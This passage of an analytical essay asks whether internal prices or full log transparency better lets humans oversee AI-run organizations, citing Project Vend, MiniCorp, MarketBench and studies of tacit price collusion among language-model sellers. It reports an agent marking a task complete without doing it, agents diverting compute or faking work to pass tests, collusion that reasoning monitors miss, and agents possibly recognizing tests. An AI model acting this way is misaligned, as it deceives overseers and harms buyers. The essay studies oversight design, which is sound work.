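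Shorter journeys reduced the number of violations by only 2% but reduced penalties by 23.4%, apparently because managers concentrated on preventing the most expensive violations. Almost three-quarters of the violations concerned health and safety at work, but environmental violations accounted for 59% of the total penalty amount.

The effect of easier travel was concentrated in companies with weak internal controls, which suggests that good controls and visits can partly replace each other. Broadband internet reduced the effect but didn't eliminate it, so managers seem to have learned remotely some of what they would have learned by visiting. Reading an AI agent's logs would be a similar kind of remote inspection.

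The study has two limits that matter for an overseer choosing between visits and accounts. It counts only violations that federal agencies found and penalized, so a visiting manager who helped a plant hide a problem would look the same in its data as one who fixed it. It also covers a kind of misconduct that internal prices would rarely expose, because a plant that skips safety checks usually reports lower costs, and an overseer who trusted its accounts might well reward it.

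Visits could also make matters worse. When a company was under strong pressure to perform, easier travel led to more misconduct at its facilities. Local managers may have seen a visit mainly as a demand for better numbers, and cut corners to produce them.

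## Does a centre that can read every log still need prices?

A human manager may have to visit a plant to find out how it is run. The headquarters of an AI-run organization could read every message its agents send and every command they run, and could question a copy of any agent. It might then learn directly what a price only summarizes, in which case an internal market would use a lot of resources to provide less information.

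### A firm run by copies

Dwarkesh Patel's *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025) describes a firm of this kind. Patel, a podcaster, was only "25% sure" that the essay was roughly right. He imagines AIs that can do almost anything a person can. In his example, Google replaces its 30,000 middle managers with copies of an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The copies review every code change and answer every customer, and a central AI that Patel calls "mega-Sundar" absorbs what they learn. The AIs exchange the numbers they compute with instead of words, so almost nothing gets lost. Patel concludes that employees would then pursue only the firm's profit.

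Such a firm would have little need for prices. If the coding unit used 12 hours per job instead of 10, mega-Sundar would know whether the cause was slow machines, hard jobs or diversion. A price alone wouldn't show the cause, just as the price of tin in Hayek's example doesn't show why tin is scarce.

In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) make the argument more formally. In their model, AI moves control to the centre by writing down local knowledge that used to exist only in people's heads and by letting headquarters process far more information. They predict larger firms and less autonomy for local managers, and find that the early evidence mostly fits, though they discuss conditions that could still favour decentralization.

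Patel concedes two points that matter for oversight. He accepts the writer Gwern Branwen's argument that a firm's internal planning has to be checked against some outside measure of success, which in a market economy is profit and loss. He also suggests that the firm might give departments more money and computing power according to their performance, which would require measuring each department separately. In a footnote, he adds that the gap between the AIs and the shareholders would widen, because the AIs would know everything and the shareholders "roughly nothing". Humans who oversee an AI-run organization are in the shareholders' position. A log that mega-Sundar can read in a second helps them only if they can read it too, or trust whoever reads it for them.

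### Lange's answer to Hayek

Economists had much the same argument about socialism in the 1930s. Vilfredo Pareto had shown that a set of equations determines market prices. But he calculated that an economy of 100 people and 700 goods would need 70,699 equations, too many for anyone to solve. Hayek and Lionel Robbins argued that planners therefore couldn't calculate the right prices in practice.

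In *On the Economic Theory of Socialism* (1936), Oskar Lange replied that planners could find the prices by trial and error. They could start with any prices, raise those of goods in short supply, lower those of goods in surplus, and repeat. *The New Socialism of Dickinson-Lange* (1943), a typescript hostile to planning, compares this to wartime rationing, in which the ministry raised the points price of salmon paste if shops ran out at six points a tin, and cut the price of sardines to two points if they didn't sell at four.

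Thirty years later, in *The Computer and the Market*, Lange wrote that his answer had become much simpler because a computer could solve the equations in less than a second. He described the market as a slow calculating device that lagged, overshot and might never settle. He conceded that some economies might be too complex for any computer, and that planners would still have to check their forecasts of consumer demand against actual sales.

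Lange wanted to keep prices as an accounting tool, but he thought planners could often calculate them without trade. A price calculated this way is called a shadow price, and it measures how much the plan would improve with one more unit of a scarce resource. Suppose headquarters has 1,000 hours of computing to divide between two units. Coding has 600 hours of work worth $5 an hour, and testing has 900 hours of work worth $4 an hour. The best plan gives 600 hours to coding and 400 to testing, and produces $4,600. An extra hour would go to testing, so the shadow price of an hour is $4.

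The Marxist economist Maurice Dobb thought even Lange's scheme kept too much of the market. He asked why managers who had already gathered the data should bid against one another for capital when they could send the data to the planners. He called the bidding a "Heath Robinson" idea, after the cartoonist who drew absurdly complicated machines. Anyone who proposes an internal market for AI agents has to answer the same question.

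### Knowledge that isn't in any log

AI has weakened some of the objections in Hayek's 1940 reply to Lange, reprinted in *Individualism and Economic Order*. Hayek expected planners to change prices too rarely, and to set one price for a whole class of goods regardless of differences in quality, time or place. Software could price every hour on every chip separately and change the prices each minute.

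But Hayek also argued that the cheapest way to make something has to be discovered, sometimes again from one day to the next. In a market, an outsider with a cheaper method can prove it by underselling everyone else. Under central pricing, the outsider must persuade the planners to permit the method before it can be proved.

MiniCorp, the simulated online retailer, illustrates the problem. Its designers gave each pairing of a search phrase and a product category a hidden number that affects how often a click leads to a sale. The agents had to attract shoppers to learn which phrases worked, and a new product attracts few without advertising. Zeng and colleagues ran the firm twice from the same starting point, but in only one run did they tell the chief executive and the heads of advertising and finance to tolerate short-term losses to learn about the market.

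| Over 26 weeks | With advice | Without advice |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on advertising | about $1,700 | about $50 |
| Revenue | about $31,000 | under $200 |
| Gross profit after advertising | $1,913 | −$7 |

(The profit figures leave out refunds, stock write-offs and overheads.)

Reading every log of the second firm would have revealed a loss of $7 but no sign that the firm had missed a profit of more than $1,900. Hayek saw this difficulty in auditing socialist managers, because the auditor has to ask what a manager could have done, not just what the manager did. Managers then put their effort into decisions they can defend afterwards, which are not always the best ones.

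Unit accounts would have been no better, since the advertising unit's account would also have shown a tiny loss. In this case an instruction from above solved the problem. An internal market might have let a bolder unit try advertising with its own budget, but a unit expecting to be judged on monthly profit might have been just as cautious.

Headquarters has a partial answer to Hayek because it can copy an AI unit. It could save the coding unit's state on Monday, run the unit once with 1,000 hours of computing and once with 800, and compare the finished jobs. If both runs finished all 100 jobs, headquarters would have evidence that the unit was asking for too much, without waiting for it to reveal a saving. Human managers can't repeat a month like this. But the method suits work such as repairing a program better than it suits selling, because headquarters can't return its customers to an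 earlier state. Zeng and colleagues could replay whole weeks only because their customers were simulated too. A copy might also behave differently if it could tell that it was in a test.

Copying also helps spread discoveries. In the run with advice, the listings agent noticed which search phrases led to sales and rewrote a charger's title to include them. Weekly sales rose from 91 to 189 at the same price. Nobody had told it to try this, so Hayek's point about discovery holds. But the discovery was then in the records, where headquarters could find it and apply it to every other product, which might have taken a human firm months.

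### Who checks the reports?

Lange's computer needs to know that coding work is worth $5 an hour and testing work $4. If those figures come from the units, each has a reason to exaggerate. Suppose the testing unit reports $6. Headquarters gives it 900 hours and leaves 100 for coding, and the organization produces

900 × $4 + 100 × $5 = $4,100

instead of $4,600. The computer has solved its problem perfectly and still wasted $500.

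In a market with hard budgets, the testing unit would have to outbid the coding unit, paying about $5 an hour for work worth $4, and would lose $900 on 900 hours. If it cares about its account, that loss gives it a reason not to exaggerate, which it would not have if it were only filling in a form. The best answer to Dobb is therefore that bidding makes the unit give something up to back its claim.

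Headquarters could also read the logs of earlier testing work and find that it was worth about $4. For familiar work this may be enough, and it avoids the risks of trade between AI agents. Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) found in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* that markets of such agents so far settle more slowly than human ones or not at all. New kinds of work have no such history, so the unit's own estimate may be the only one available.

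Hayek would have doubted this market too. He called competition between managers who own nothing "quasi-competition", because the official who approves their plans is really responsible. When the testing unit loses $900, it loses headquarters' money. His argument supports trade between two units with the same owner much less than it supports prices that outsiders are free to undercut.

Reading the logs takes resources and still leaves gaps. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) gives three reasons why an AI supervisor doesn't know everything its agents know. Each agent can take in only a limited amount of text, so the supervisor hasn't seen everything its agents have. An agent's behaviour is hard to predict from its billions of parameters. And an agent's explanation of a decision may be selective or composed after the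 fact. A supervisor can collect an agent's commands and intermediate results, but checking them takes more resources.

Rauba and colleagues also warn that supervision will become harder if agents do more of their reasoning in internal numbers instead of words. That is a problem for Patel's firm, because communication that lets copies understand one another almost perfectly would be very hard for a human to follow. Patel suggests that firms may want their AIs to keep communicating in discrete symbols, because having to compress a thought makes it more useful, but he adds that the symbols needn't be natural language.

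More thorough checking costs more. Repeating all of the coding unit's 100 monthly jobs would double its $3,000 computing bill. Repeating only the ten most expensive would add a few hundred dollars, and the unit's account shows which ten those are. Skimming all the logs might cost even less, but it can miss a false statement that looks routine.

Some of the false statements will be mistakes. Before a conference in June 2026, Andon Labs gave about 25 Fortune journalists an AI agent called Vendo to buy things for the attendees. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* that Vendo lost track of several requests, recorded items as bought when they weren't, and ordered everything the night before. It seems to have been overwhelmed rather than deceitful. Headquarters would have learned nothing by reading Vendo's notes more carefully, because the notes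 were wrong, but a list of card payments would have exposed the error at once. Checking notes against a seller's records in this way requires neither an internal price nor a clever reader.

### Project Vend: an AI manager for an AI shopkeeper

Project Vend tested a small version of Patel's idea by making one AI manage another built on the same model. In the first phase, a version of Anthropic's Claude called Claudius ran a shop in the company's San Francisco office by itself. It lost money, partly because staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes well below cost.

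Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which the company and Andon Labs switched to newer models and gave Claudius better tools, including a stock system that always displayed what it had paid for each item. They opened machines in New York and London and added an agent called Clothius to make T-shirts and other branded goods. They also gave Claudius a chief executive, Seymour Cash, who set targets such as selling 100 items in a week. Cash told Claudius that all financial decisions needed Cash's approval and that no price could leave a margin below 50%.

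After Cash arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. Cash also refused more than a hundred requests from Claudius to treat customers leniently, but it approved roughly 89% of all such requests. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both gave up the whole price of an item, whereas a discount gives up only part.

Anthropic didn't publish the number of each, so the amounts in the table are invented. They follow the reported proportions and show how a manager could nearly eliminate discounts and still give away more.

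| Concession | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Discounts of $2 | 100 = $200 | 20 = $40 |
| Free items worth $10 | 10 = $100 | 5 = $50 |
| Refunds of $10 | 10 = $100 | 30 = $300 |
| Store credits of $10 | 10 = $100 | 20 = $200 |
| Total | $500 | $590 |

An overseer who looked only at discounts would have been very pleased. An account that added up every kind of concession could have shown that discounts had been replaced by other concessions. Keeping such an account is ordinary bookkeeping for a shop, and it doesn't require Claudius and Cash to trade with each other.

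The shop did start to make money, and weeks with a negative margin almost disappeared. Anthropic thinks this may have happened in spite of Cash. It gives more of the credit to better instructions and a rule that made Claudius look up costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Separating the roles of Claudius and Clothius also seems to have helped. Staff had also begun to tire of haggling, so part of the fall in discounts may not have been due to Cash. With so many changes at once and no comparison shop, nobody can tell how much each contributed.

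Anthropic says Cash failed because it was the same underlying model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots. Suppose a shopkeeper fails to spot 20% of bad deals. If a manager with independent judgment also misses 20%, only 4% get past both. If the manager is a copy that misses exactly the same deals, 20% still get through. Hadfield and Koh warn that in firms generally, the errors of copied agents may not cancel out. Patel's 30,000 copied managers would be no safer than one manager if they all had the same weakness.

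An internal price would probably have suffered from the same weakness. Anthropic suspects that training its agents to be helpful made them do business like a friend who wants to be nice. If Cash had sold stock to Claudius, both the buyer and the seller would have had this tendency when they agreed on a price. An outside benchmark would have been more useful. When staff tried to buy gold bars for less than the market price, anyone could have caught the problem by looking up the price of gold.

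A hard budget would also have limited concessions even if Cash's judgment was poor. With a limit of $200 a month, Cash would have had to refuse any further concessions, though it might have favoured the wrong customers. Neither a budget nor an account would have caught its mistake over onions. Cash and Claudius were ready to fix January's onion price in advance until a member of staff told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. The deal was for only $260 of onions, so it would hardly have stood out in the accounts.

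These failures involved models from 2025. By June 2026, Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson was saying that the vending business ran so well it had become a bit boring, according to Lichtenberg. Better models may make fewer bad deals, but a manager that is a copy of the shopkeeper would still tend to miss the ones that remain.

### MiniCorp: an ignored request

MiniCorp comes closer to testing transparency, because every agent could see the same business data. The agents all ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol and differed only in what they were allowed to do. Each simulated week they read the data, wrote to one another and proposed decisions. An AI chief executive accepted or rejected each proposal, and accepted proposals took effect the following week. The simulator recorded every message, database query, proposal and ruling.

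Across 30,248 pieces of work, the chief executive most often rejected proposals that spent money. It rejected 29% of those about restocking and logistics and 25% of those about advertising and pricing, but only 13% of those about faulty products, where the usual remedy was to set the stock aside at no cost. Nobody had told it to be stricter about spending. So a manager can watch spending closely without an internal market, and a manager built on the same model as its staff isn't always as lenient as Seymour Cash. But the rejection rates don't show whether the chief executive judged well, because Zeng and colleagues don't report how many of the rejected proposals would have made money.

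They also planted problems in the simulation to see whether the firm would respond. They ran each of ten situations twice for eight weeks, and counted a success if an agent proposed the right action and the chief executive approved it. The firm succeeded in 11 of the 20 runs and did part of what was needed in another four. When one supplier was sending many defective goods, the agents audited it and held back stock but did not replace the supplier in either run. When four urgent problems arrived together, they worked on the most noticeable one instead of the one that was getting worse.

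In one of the successes, six products were off sale because the system listed them as out of stock, although the warehouse had them. The supply agent noticed in the first week but couldn't put them back on sale, so it wrote to the demand agent, which could. The demand agent already had the same data but had planned other work for the week. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the message drew its attention to the problem rather than giving it new information. A centre that can read every log has the same limit, because it still has to decide which logs to look at and may choose the wrong ones.

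In the most worrying episode, the supply agent found 19 products that were still on sale with no stock and asked the demand agent to pause them. The demand agent sent back long replies full of data that never addressed the request, then marked the task as complete without pausing any of the products. Zeng and colleagues call this evasive, but they don't establish why the agent did it, and it may have lost track of the task.

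Unit accounts would have been a poor way to catch this. If the firm was still advertising any of the 19 sold-out products, that product's account would have shown spending with no sales. Otherwise, leaving the product on the site would have cost almost nothing that week. The false report also cost nothing, so no bill would have recorded it. Comparing the stock list with the list of products on sale would have revealed all 19 the same day, and comparing completed tasks with the agents' actions would have revealed the false report.

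This episode favours the transparency side, since the record contained everything needed to expose the demand agent. But someone had to read the exchange and notice what was missing from a detailed, plausible answer. In a market, the buyer does some of this checking. A supply agent that had promised to pay for 19 paused products would have had a reason to count them first. The firm could get the same check without money by letting the agent that requests a job, not the agent that does it, mark the job as complete. A right to refuse the demand agent's price would also have achieved little, because pausing products was that agent's job and the supply agent had no other agent to turn to.

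Neither experiment compared an internal market with command. Claudius and Cash didn't buy from each other, and MiniCorp's agents needed approval, not money, to act. MiniCorp's designers could make this comparison because they can save a week and replay it. They could run the same firm once with a chief executive who approves each proposal and once with units that pay one another from hard budgets. They could plant the same problems in both runs, then have an overseer who doesn't know what the problems are try to find them from each set of records.

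## Do prices restrain or expose misaligned AI agents?

Nobody has run that comparison, so the evidence on AI agents and prices comes from economic theory and simpler experiments. In theory, prices can discourage an agent that cares about profit from diverting resources. The experiments suggest that an overseer can't yet learn much from the prices agents ask.

### How a price can discourage diversion

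The AI agent in Pinter's model values its firm's profit, but it also values a score that it earns by diverting computing capacity to an unauthorized task. It diverts capacity until one more unit would cost as much in expected profit as it would add to the score:

m(X) × Π_a = ψ / (b0 + b)

- b is the capacity this agent diverts, and X is the total that all agents in the economy divert.
- Π_a is the marginal profit, or what one more unit of useful computing would add to the firm's profit.
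- m(X) is the share of profit that the firm can expect to keep, given the risk of a disaster that hits every firm.
- ψ measures how much the agent values the score.
- b0 sets how fast the appeal of diversion fades. If it is small, the first few diverted units are very attractive and later ones much less so.

Suppose ψ is 12, b0 is 1 and m is 1. If the marginal profit is 2, the agent diverts 5 units, because 12 / (1 + 5) = 2. If the marginal profit rises to 3, it diverts only 3 units. At 12 or more it diverts nothing, although it still values the score just as much. So if an agent behaves well when useful work is very profitable, an overseer can't conclude that its goals are sound.

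In the basic model, diversion raises the marginal profit from useful computing, partly through wages. Firms need human workers alongside useful computing, so when agents divert more computing, firms want fewer workers, wages fall, and each remaining unit of useful computing becomes more profitable. Pinter calls this "price discipline".

An AI-run organization has few human workers. To examine how this affects diversion, Pinter reduces the share of tasks that need people from 65% to 55%. Wages then restrain agents less, but useful computing becomes more valuable because it performs more of the tasks. In the numerical example, diversion falls from 11.4% of capacity to 6.6%.

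Prices of goods can have a similar effect. If device makers get more AI capacity and produce more devices, software becomes relatively scarce and its price rises. The higher price draws some of the software agents' capacity back into useful work. In one of Pinter's examples, this reduction in diversion slightly outweighs the extra diversion in the device industry, so each added unit of capacity reduces total diversion by about 0.02 units.

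These are market prices, which no single firm controls. Headquarters could try to imitate them by paying the coding unit more for each finished job, since the payment stays inside the organization. But in Pinter's model only real work earns profit. If headquarters paid for any job that passed a test, a higher price would also reward the coding unit more for faking jobs. No price could restrain an agent that didn't care about profit.

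### When agents expect others to divert

Diversion also makes a common loss more likely, for example because a failure at one firm spreads through shared systems. If q is the probability of such a loss and ρ is the fraction of income that survives it, then

m = 1 − q + ρq

With a 25% chance of losing 80% of income, m is 0.8. In the example with a marginal profit of 3, useful work is then worth 2.4 to the agent, so the agent diverts 4 units again instead of 3. The score doesn't fall with m, because an agent can pass its test today even if the firm later loses the income.

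Price discipline and this risk have opposite effects, so the same economy can settle in more than one state. With one set of parameter values, agents divert about 3%, 35% or 87% of capacity. If agents expect each other to divert little, useful work is worth doing and they all divert little, but if they expect each other to divert a lot, they all do. The 35% state is unstable because small errors in the agents' expectations grow.

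This should worry an overseer, because diversion could be 3% or 87% without any agent's goals being different. But the example uses invented values, and Pinter doesn't model how an economy would move from one state to the other.

To get more realistic values, Pinter collected twelve assessments from four language models. Their central estimates all led to a single state, with between 1.0% and 6.6% of capacity diverted, and the common risk added at most 0.13 percentage points. This is weak evidence that diversion is low, because Pinter had asked most of the models how much agents would divert without the common risk, and the low figures mostly repeat their answers. Two of the models' more extreme scenarios implied common losses with probabilities of about 68% and 83%.

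The basic model also assumes that each agent is too small to affect wages or the common risk. An AI that directed the agents of many firms would take both into account. It would gain from diversion because the resulting fall in wages would reduce its firms' costs, but it would also lose more from a disaster. Pinter finds that putting more firms under one controller can increase or reduce diversion.

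### More checking, less diversion

Pinter also lets owners pay for verification, such as hidden tests, which lowers ψ by making it harder to earn credit for fake work. If hidden tests cut ψ from 12 to 6, an agent facing a marginal profit of 2 diverts 2 units instead of 5.

When every firm adds tests, however, useful production grows, wages rise and the marginal profit falls. If the marginal profit falls to 1.5, each agent diverts 3 units. The tests still help, but less than a firm would expect if it were the only one adding them. Pinter finds that extra verification therefore doesn't always make people better off. Moving a little money from new computing capacity to verification does make them better off, at least if firms start from the mix they would choose for themselves. Better control makes up for the smaller capacity, and the risk of a common loss falls.

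None of this detects misalignment, because the owner already knows what the agent wants. Pinter leaves private information for future research. An overseer who doesn't know an agent's goals would have to infer them from its behavior, including the prices it offers.

### What AI agents' bids reveal

A bid is informative only if the bidder knows something about its own costs and abilities. *MarketBench* tests whether language models have this knowledge, using 93 bugs from open-source software projects. The researchers asked six models how likely they were to fix each bug in one attempt and how many tokens they would need, then compared these estimates with actual runs.

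| Language model | Average stated chance of success | Actual success rate | Estimated tokens | Actual tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.5% | 80.6% | 14,774 | 35,820 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 92.9% | 80.6% | 1,801 | 55,969 |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.2% | 80.6% | 2,909 | 25,036 |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 66.3% | 79.6% | 2,647 | 3,970 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% | 77.4% | 18,333 | 53,085 |
| GPT-5-mini | 61.4% | 75.3% | 2,595 | 28,276 |

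The models were about equally good at the work but differed greatly in confidence. Only the two Claude models predicted their own results better than guessing the average success rate for every bug would have. All six underestimated their token use, Gemini by a factor of 31. Part of that error may be because the question asked about a single attempt, while the actual runs let the models test and revise their work.

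The researchers then calculated the lowest payment at which each model would expect to break even, if it had to pay a $2 penalty for failing:

bid = (token cost + $2 × chance of failure) / chance of success

Suppose the tokens for a job cost $0.10. A model that knew its true success rate of 80.6% would bid about $0.61. The bid would be $0.26 at Gemini's average confidence and $1.32 at GPT-5.2's. In the simulated auctions, a model won if it bid less than a limit drawn at random between $0 and $1. Gemini won 85% of the time and GPT-5.2 won 5%, although they fixed bugs at the same rate. An overseer who took a low bid as a sign of an efficient unit would have been wrong, because the bids differed mostly due to the models' confidence.

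Errors this large also make dishonesty hard to recognize. If an honest agent can underestimate its token use by a factor of 31, an overseer can't treat a twofold error as a sign of diversion.

Telling the models about their past results helped a little. The researchers added a short note with each model's previous success rate, its usual over- or underconfidence, and how far it tended to underestimate its token use. The average stated chance of success rose from 72.7% to 80.6%, close to the actual rate of 79.0%, but average profit in the auctions didn't improve. The note corrected the models' general level of confidence but didn't help them identify which bugs they could fix. The researchers also already had the records used to write the note, and by Holmstrom's test, a bid that only repeats an agent's track record adds nothing for an overseer who has that record.

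*MarketBench* also compared bidding with central assignment on a small scale. Six models bid for 50 of the tasks, and in a separate run another AI read the task descriptions and assigned the work. The models fixed 23 bugs under bidding and 27 under central assignment. But an earlier run of the same bidding system had fixed 29, so the difference could easily be chance. In the run that fixed 23, Gemini bid aggressively and won jobs that other models would probably have done better. The bidding system wasn't a full internal market, since the operator paid the models' costs.

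These models were recent in April 2026, and later ones may judge themselves more accurately. But an agent that judges its costs accurately can still ask for more than those costs justify.

### Sellers that avoid competing

A buyer's right to refuse a price exposes an overcharge only if another seller charges less. Suppose an hour of computing costs each of three internal units $3 to supply, and all three charge $4. The coding unit gains nothing by switching, so no seller loses customers and the overseer sees nothing unusual. The sellers can keep the price at $4 without communicating, through tacit collusion, in which each keeps its price high because it expects the others to do the same.

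Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, tested nine language models in simulated markets. Each market had two or three sellers, all running the same model. In each of 300 rounds, an agent saw the previous round's prices and its own total profit, reasoned step by step, and set a new price. Lee and Park instructed it to maximize long-run profit and, in half the conditions, reminded it that a lower price might attract customers. A product cost 1.00 to supply. With two sellers, the competitive price was about 1.47, and the price that maximized their combined profit, which a monopolist would charge, was about 1.92, or 31% higher.

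Lee and Park measured collusion by profit rather than price. On their scale, 0% means sellers earned what they would under competition, and 100% means they earned as much as a monopolist. The table shows the four models that scored above zero. The other five, all open models, often undercut one another so much that their profits fell below the competitive level.

| Language model | Two sellers, as reported | Two sellers, corrected | Three sellers |
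|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 79% | 36% |
| GPT-5 | 56% | 30% | 27% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 8% | 19% |
| Mistral 7B | 18% | −14% | 10% |

The correction is needed because some rounds with two sellers scored 116%, which should be impossible. The demand formula that Lee and Park describe gives profits of about 0.223 under competition and 0.337 under monopoly, but they used 0.183 and 0.316. Their benchmarks for three sellers are about right. After the correction, it is no longer true that adding a third seller reduced collusion for every model. Each three-seller figure is also an average of only six runs, and the runs varied widely.

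Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, measured prices directly, using agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1. Two agents instructed to pursue long-run profit settled on prices about 22% above the competitive level. The gap was only 10% if one agent mainly pursued immediate profit, and 7% if one had less access to its rival's past prices. It was 36% with three sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five.

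Results depend heavily on how the market is set up. In Jun Yeong Lee's *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), markets of four Claude Haiku 4.5 sellers reached 79% on the same kind of profit scale, compared with 19% for three sellers in Lee and Park's test. Jun Yeong Lee's sellers saw the last 20 rounds of prices and could leave themselves short notes, which may have helped them settle on a high price. A result from one simulated market is therefore a poor forecast of what units in a real organization would do.

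### Can an overseer find collusion by reading the reasoning?

Lee and Park compared what agents wrote with what they did. For two-seller markets, they had another language model list the causes each agent mentioned, such as a rival's price affecting its own. They used statistical tests to find which factors predicted the agent's prices. They also checked whether an agent that described itself as cooperative or competitive priced that way.

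GPT-5's reasoning matched its behaviour most closely, yet it still earned more than it would have under competition. Claude Sonnet 4.5 colluded most, and when it wrote about cooperating, it set its prices to match. Across the nine models, collusion had no clear relationship with how well a model's reasoning matched its behaviour, though nine models are too few to rule out a moderate one. A monitor that looked for lies would have missed these agents, because an agent can truthfully write that it is keeping its price up to avoid a price war.

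Lee and Park conclude that reading the models' reasoning can't be the only safeguard. Their title makes the stronger claim that it "cannot detect" collusion, but they didn't show this. They didn't test a monitor that looked for cooperative plans, and they acknowledge that a regulator could have identified the Claude models' coordination from their reasoning alone. Their measure of behaviour was also crude, because it classed a price as cooperative only if it was above the rival's last price. Two sellers holding the same high price would have counted as neutral.

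An earlier experiment suggests that agents' reasoning does affect the prices they set. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) reports that when Fish and colleagues inserted worries about a price war into agents' reasoning, the agents charged significantly more, and that they charged less when the inserted thoughts were about undercutting.

However, searching agents' notes for mentions of collusion would be a poor way to detect it. In Jun Yeong Lee's markets, DeepSeek agents mentioned collusion in 34% of their notes and Claude agents in 21%, yet markets made up only of DeepSeek sellers were far more competitive. Agents based on GPT-5-nano almost never mentioned it, but most of their markets drifted to prices higher than a monopolist would charge.

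### Looking for collusion in the prices

An overseer can also ignore the reasoning and look for price patterns that are more common when sellers collude, a test economists call a screen. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) reports that electricity regulators routinely look for bids that bunch together and for generators that withhold capacity at the same time. A suspicious result leads to a closer audit.

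The most direct screen compares sellers' margins with those they would earn under competition. In Lee and Park's two-seller market, the competitive price leaves a margin of 0.47 / 1.47, or 32%, and the monopoly price leaves 48%. An overseer might investigate sellers whose margins stay above 40%. To calculate the competitive margin, the overseer must know every seller's costs and how buyers respond to prices. Headquarters can look up its own units' costs, but usually not those of outside suppliers.

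Profit alone is a poor guide to whether AI sellers are harming buyers. In Jun Yeong Lee's markets of four GPT-5-nano sellers, the average price was 2.62, about twice the competitive price of 1.33 and well above the monopoly price of 2.05. So many buyers left that profits were lower than under competition. A screen for high profits alone would have missed these markets, although buyers were worse off than under a cartel.

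Unusually stable prices are another warning sign, though competitive markets can have them too. In that experiment, prices nearly always settled in markets of only Claude or only Gemini sellers, and most of these markets then stayed close to monopoly profit. Prices also settled in 14 of the 20 DeepSeek runs, but 10 of the 20 ended near the competitive outcome, so at least four competitive markets had stable prices. Costs never changed, which gave honest sellers little reason to change their prices. In a real organization, stability would be more suspicious if the computing units kept charging $4 after the cost of chips had fallen.

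Lee and Park also suggest checking whether margins are higher in markets with fewer sellers. This alone is weak evidence of collusion, because margins are higher with fewer sellers even when they compete honestly. With the same costs and demand, competitive margins fall from 32% with two sellers to 27% with three and 25% with four, so an overseer would have to look for a steeper fall. Collusion doesn't always produce that pattern. The agents in Keppo and colleagues' experiment raised prices more with three sellers than with two.

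A screen may also show that prices are too high without showing who is responsible. When Jun Yeong Lee put two Gemini sellers in a market with two DeepSeek sellers, prices settled much higher than in a market with only DeepSeek sellers. Gemini pulled prices up, but it charged 1.85 on average while DeepSeek charged 1.79, so DeepSeek won more customers and made more profit. An overseer who punished the most profitable sellers would have picked DeepSeek, which followed Gemini's lead, and one who punished Gemini would have left the main beneficiary alone.

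Punishing an AI agent is also difficult because, as Idowu and colleagues note, a developer can copy or slightly alter a sanctioned agent and present it as a new one. If headquarters controls which agents run in its units, it can prevent this more easily than a regulator can.

Showing each agent invented prices from its rivals can help narrow down the suspects. If a computing unit keeps charging $4 when every rival in the test charges $3.10, it may not be trying to win customers. Lee and Park suggest such tests but warn that they take more computing and may fail if agents recognize them.

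### Copies of one model as bidders

Asking several suppliers for a price is useful because they are unlikely to make the same mistake, but copies of one language model often do. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten agents based on the same model bet on the answers to questions. The market was right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single agent working alone (70.2%).

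The reason is that their errors were correlated. If N forecasters have errors with an average correlation of r, together they are worth roughly

N / (1 + (N − 1) × r)

independent forecasters. Copies of one model had a correlation of about 0.68, so ten of them were worth about 1.4. Agents based on different models had a correlation of about 0.40, so ten of those would be worth about 2.2. Using different models helps, but much less than ten independent opinions would. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found shared errors across models, especially large ones and those from the same company.

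An auction among copies has the same weakness. If ten copies of Gemini had bid in *MarketBench*, all of them would probably have been overconfident, and the lowest bid would have been no better a guide to the job's cost. A buyer that is a copy of the seller is also a poor check on it, as the blind spots shared by the agents in Project Vend suggest.

Copies also make a standard sign of bid-rigging unreliable. If four human-run firms all submitted an unusual price of exactly 3.00, an investigator would suspect a secret agreement. In Jun Yeong Lee's experiment, all 220 Gemini sellers opened at exactly 3.00 and all 220 Claude sellers at exactly 2.50, before seeing any rival's price. Copies are very likely to match whether or not they have coordinated, so in the odds formula a match is almost no evidence of an agreement. In four of the 20 all-Gemini markets, the sellers stayed at 3.00, a price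 so high that each earned less than half of what it would have earned under competition.

Mixing models doesn't reliably restore competition. Jun Yeong Lee found no significant difference overall between mixed and single-model markets. Two Gemini and two Claude sellers together got 92% of the way to monopoly profit, more than either model did alone. Markets with four sellers, each using a different company's model, averaged only 2%, but in some of those runs sellers priced below the competitive level, while other runs were near monopoly. Keppo and colleagues found that pairing a larger and a smaller version of a model left prices 21% above the competitive level. Prices were only 2% to 8% above it when they paired a language model with a simpler program that learned only by trial and error and couldn't follow the language model's attempts to cooperate.

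## How could internal charges be designed so that overseers can trust them?

Mixing models doesn't reliably make AI sellers compete, so an organization that wants informative prices also needs rules for measuring use, setting prices and investigating problems. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "singular governance" for a system in which one organization governs every agent. Trade between units of an AI-run organization fits this description, so headquarters can impose these rules on its own, at least until a unit buys from outside.

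Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, make the fullest proposal of this kind for AI agents. They worry that many limited agents could together become as capable as a general intelligence without anyone noticing. They propose requiring such agents to trade in a controlled market with verified identities, tamper-proof records, automatic halts, and deposits that agents forfeit if they misbehave. The proposal is for markets with many owners, but several of its measures would also suit units with the same owner.

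### Who keeps the meter?

A unit shouldn't control the meter that determines its own bill. The intruder at Berkeley switched off accounting whenever he could, and a coding unit that controlled its own meter could do the same. The computing unit shouldn't control the meter either, because it earns more by overstating use.

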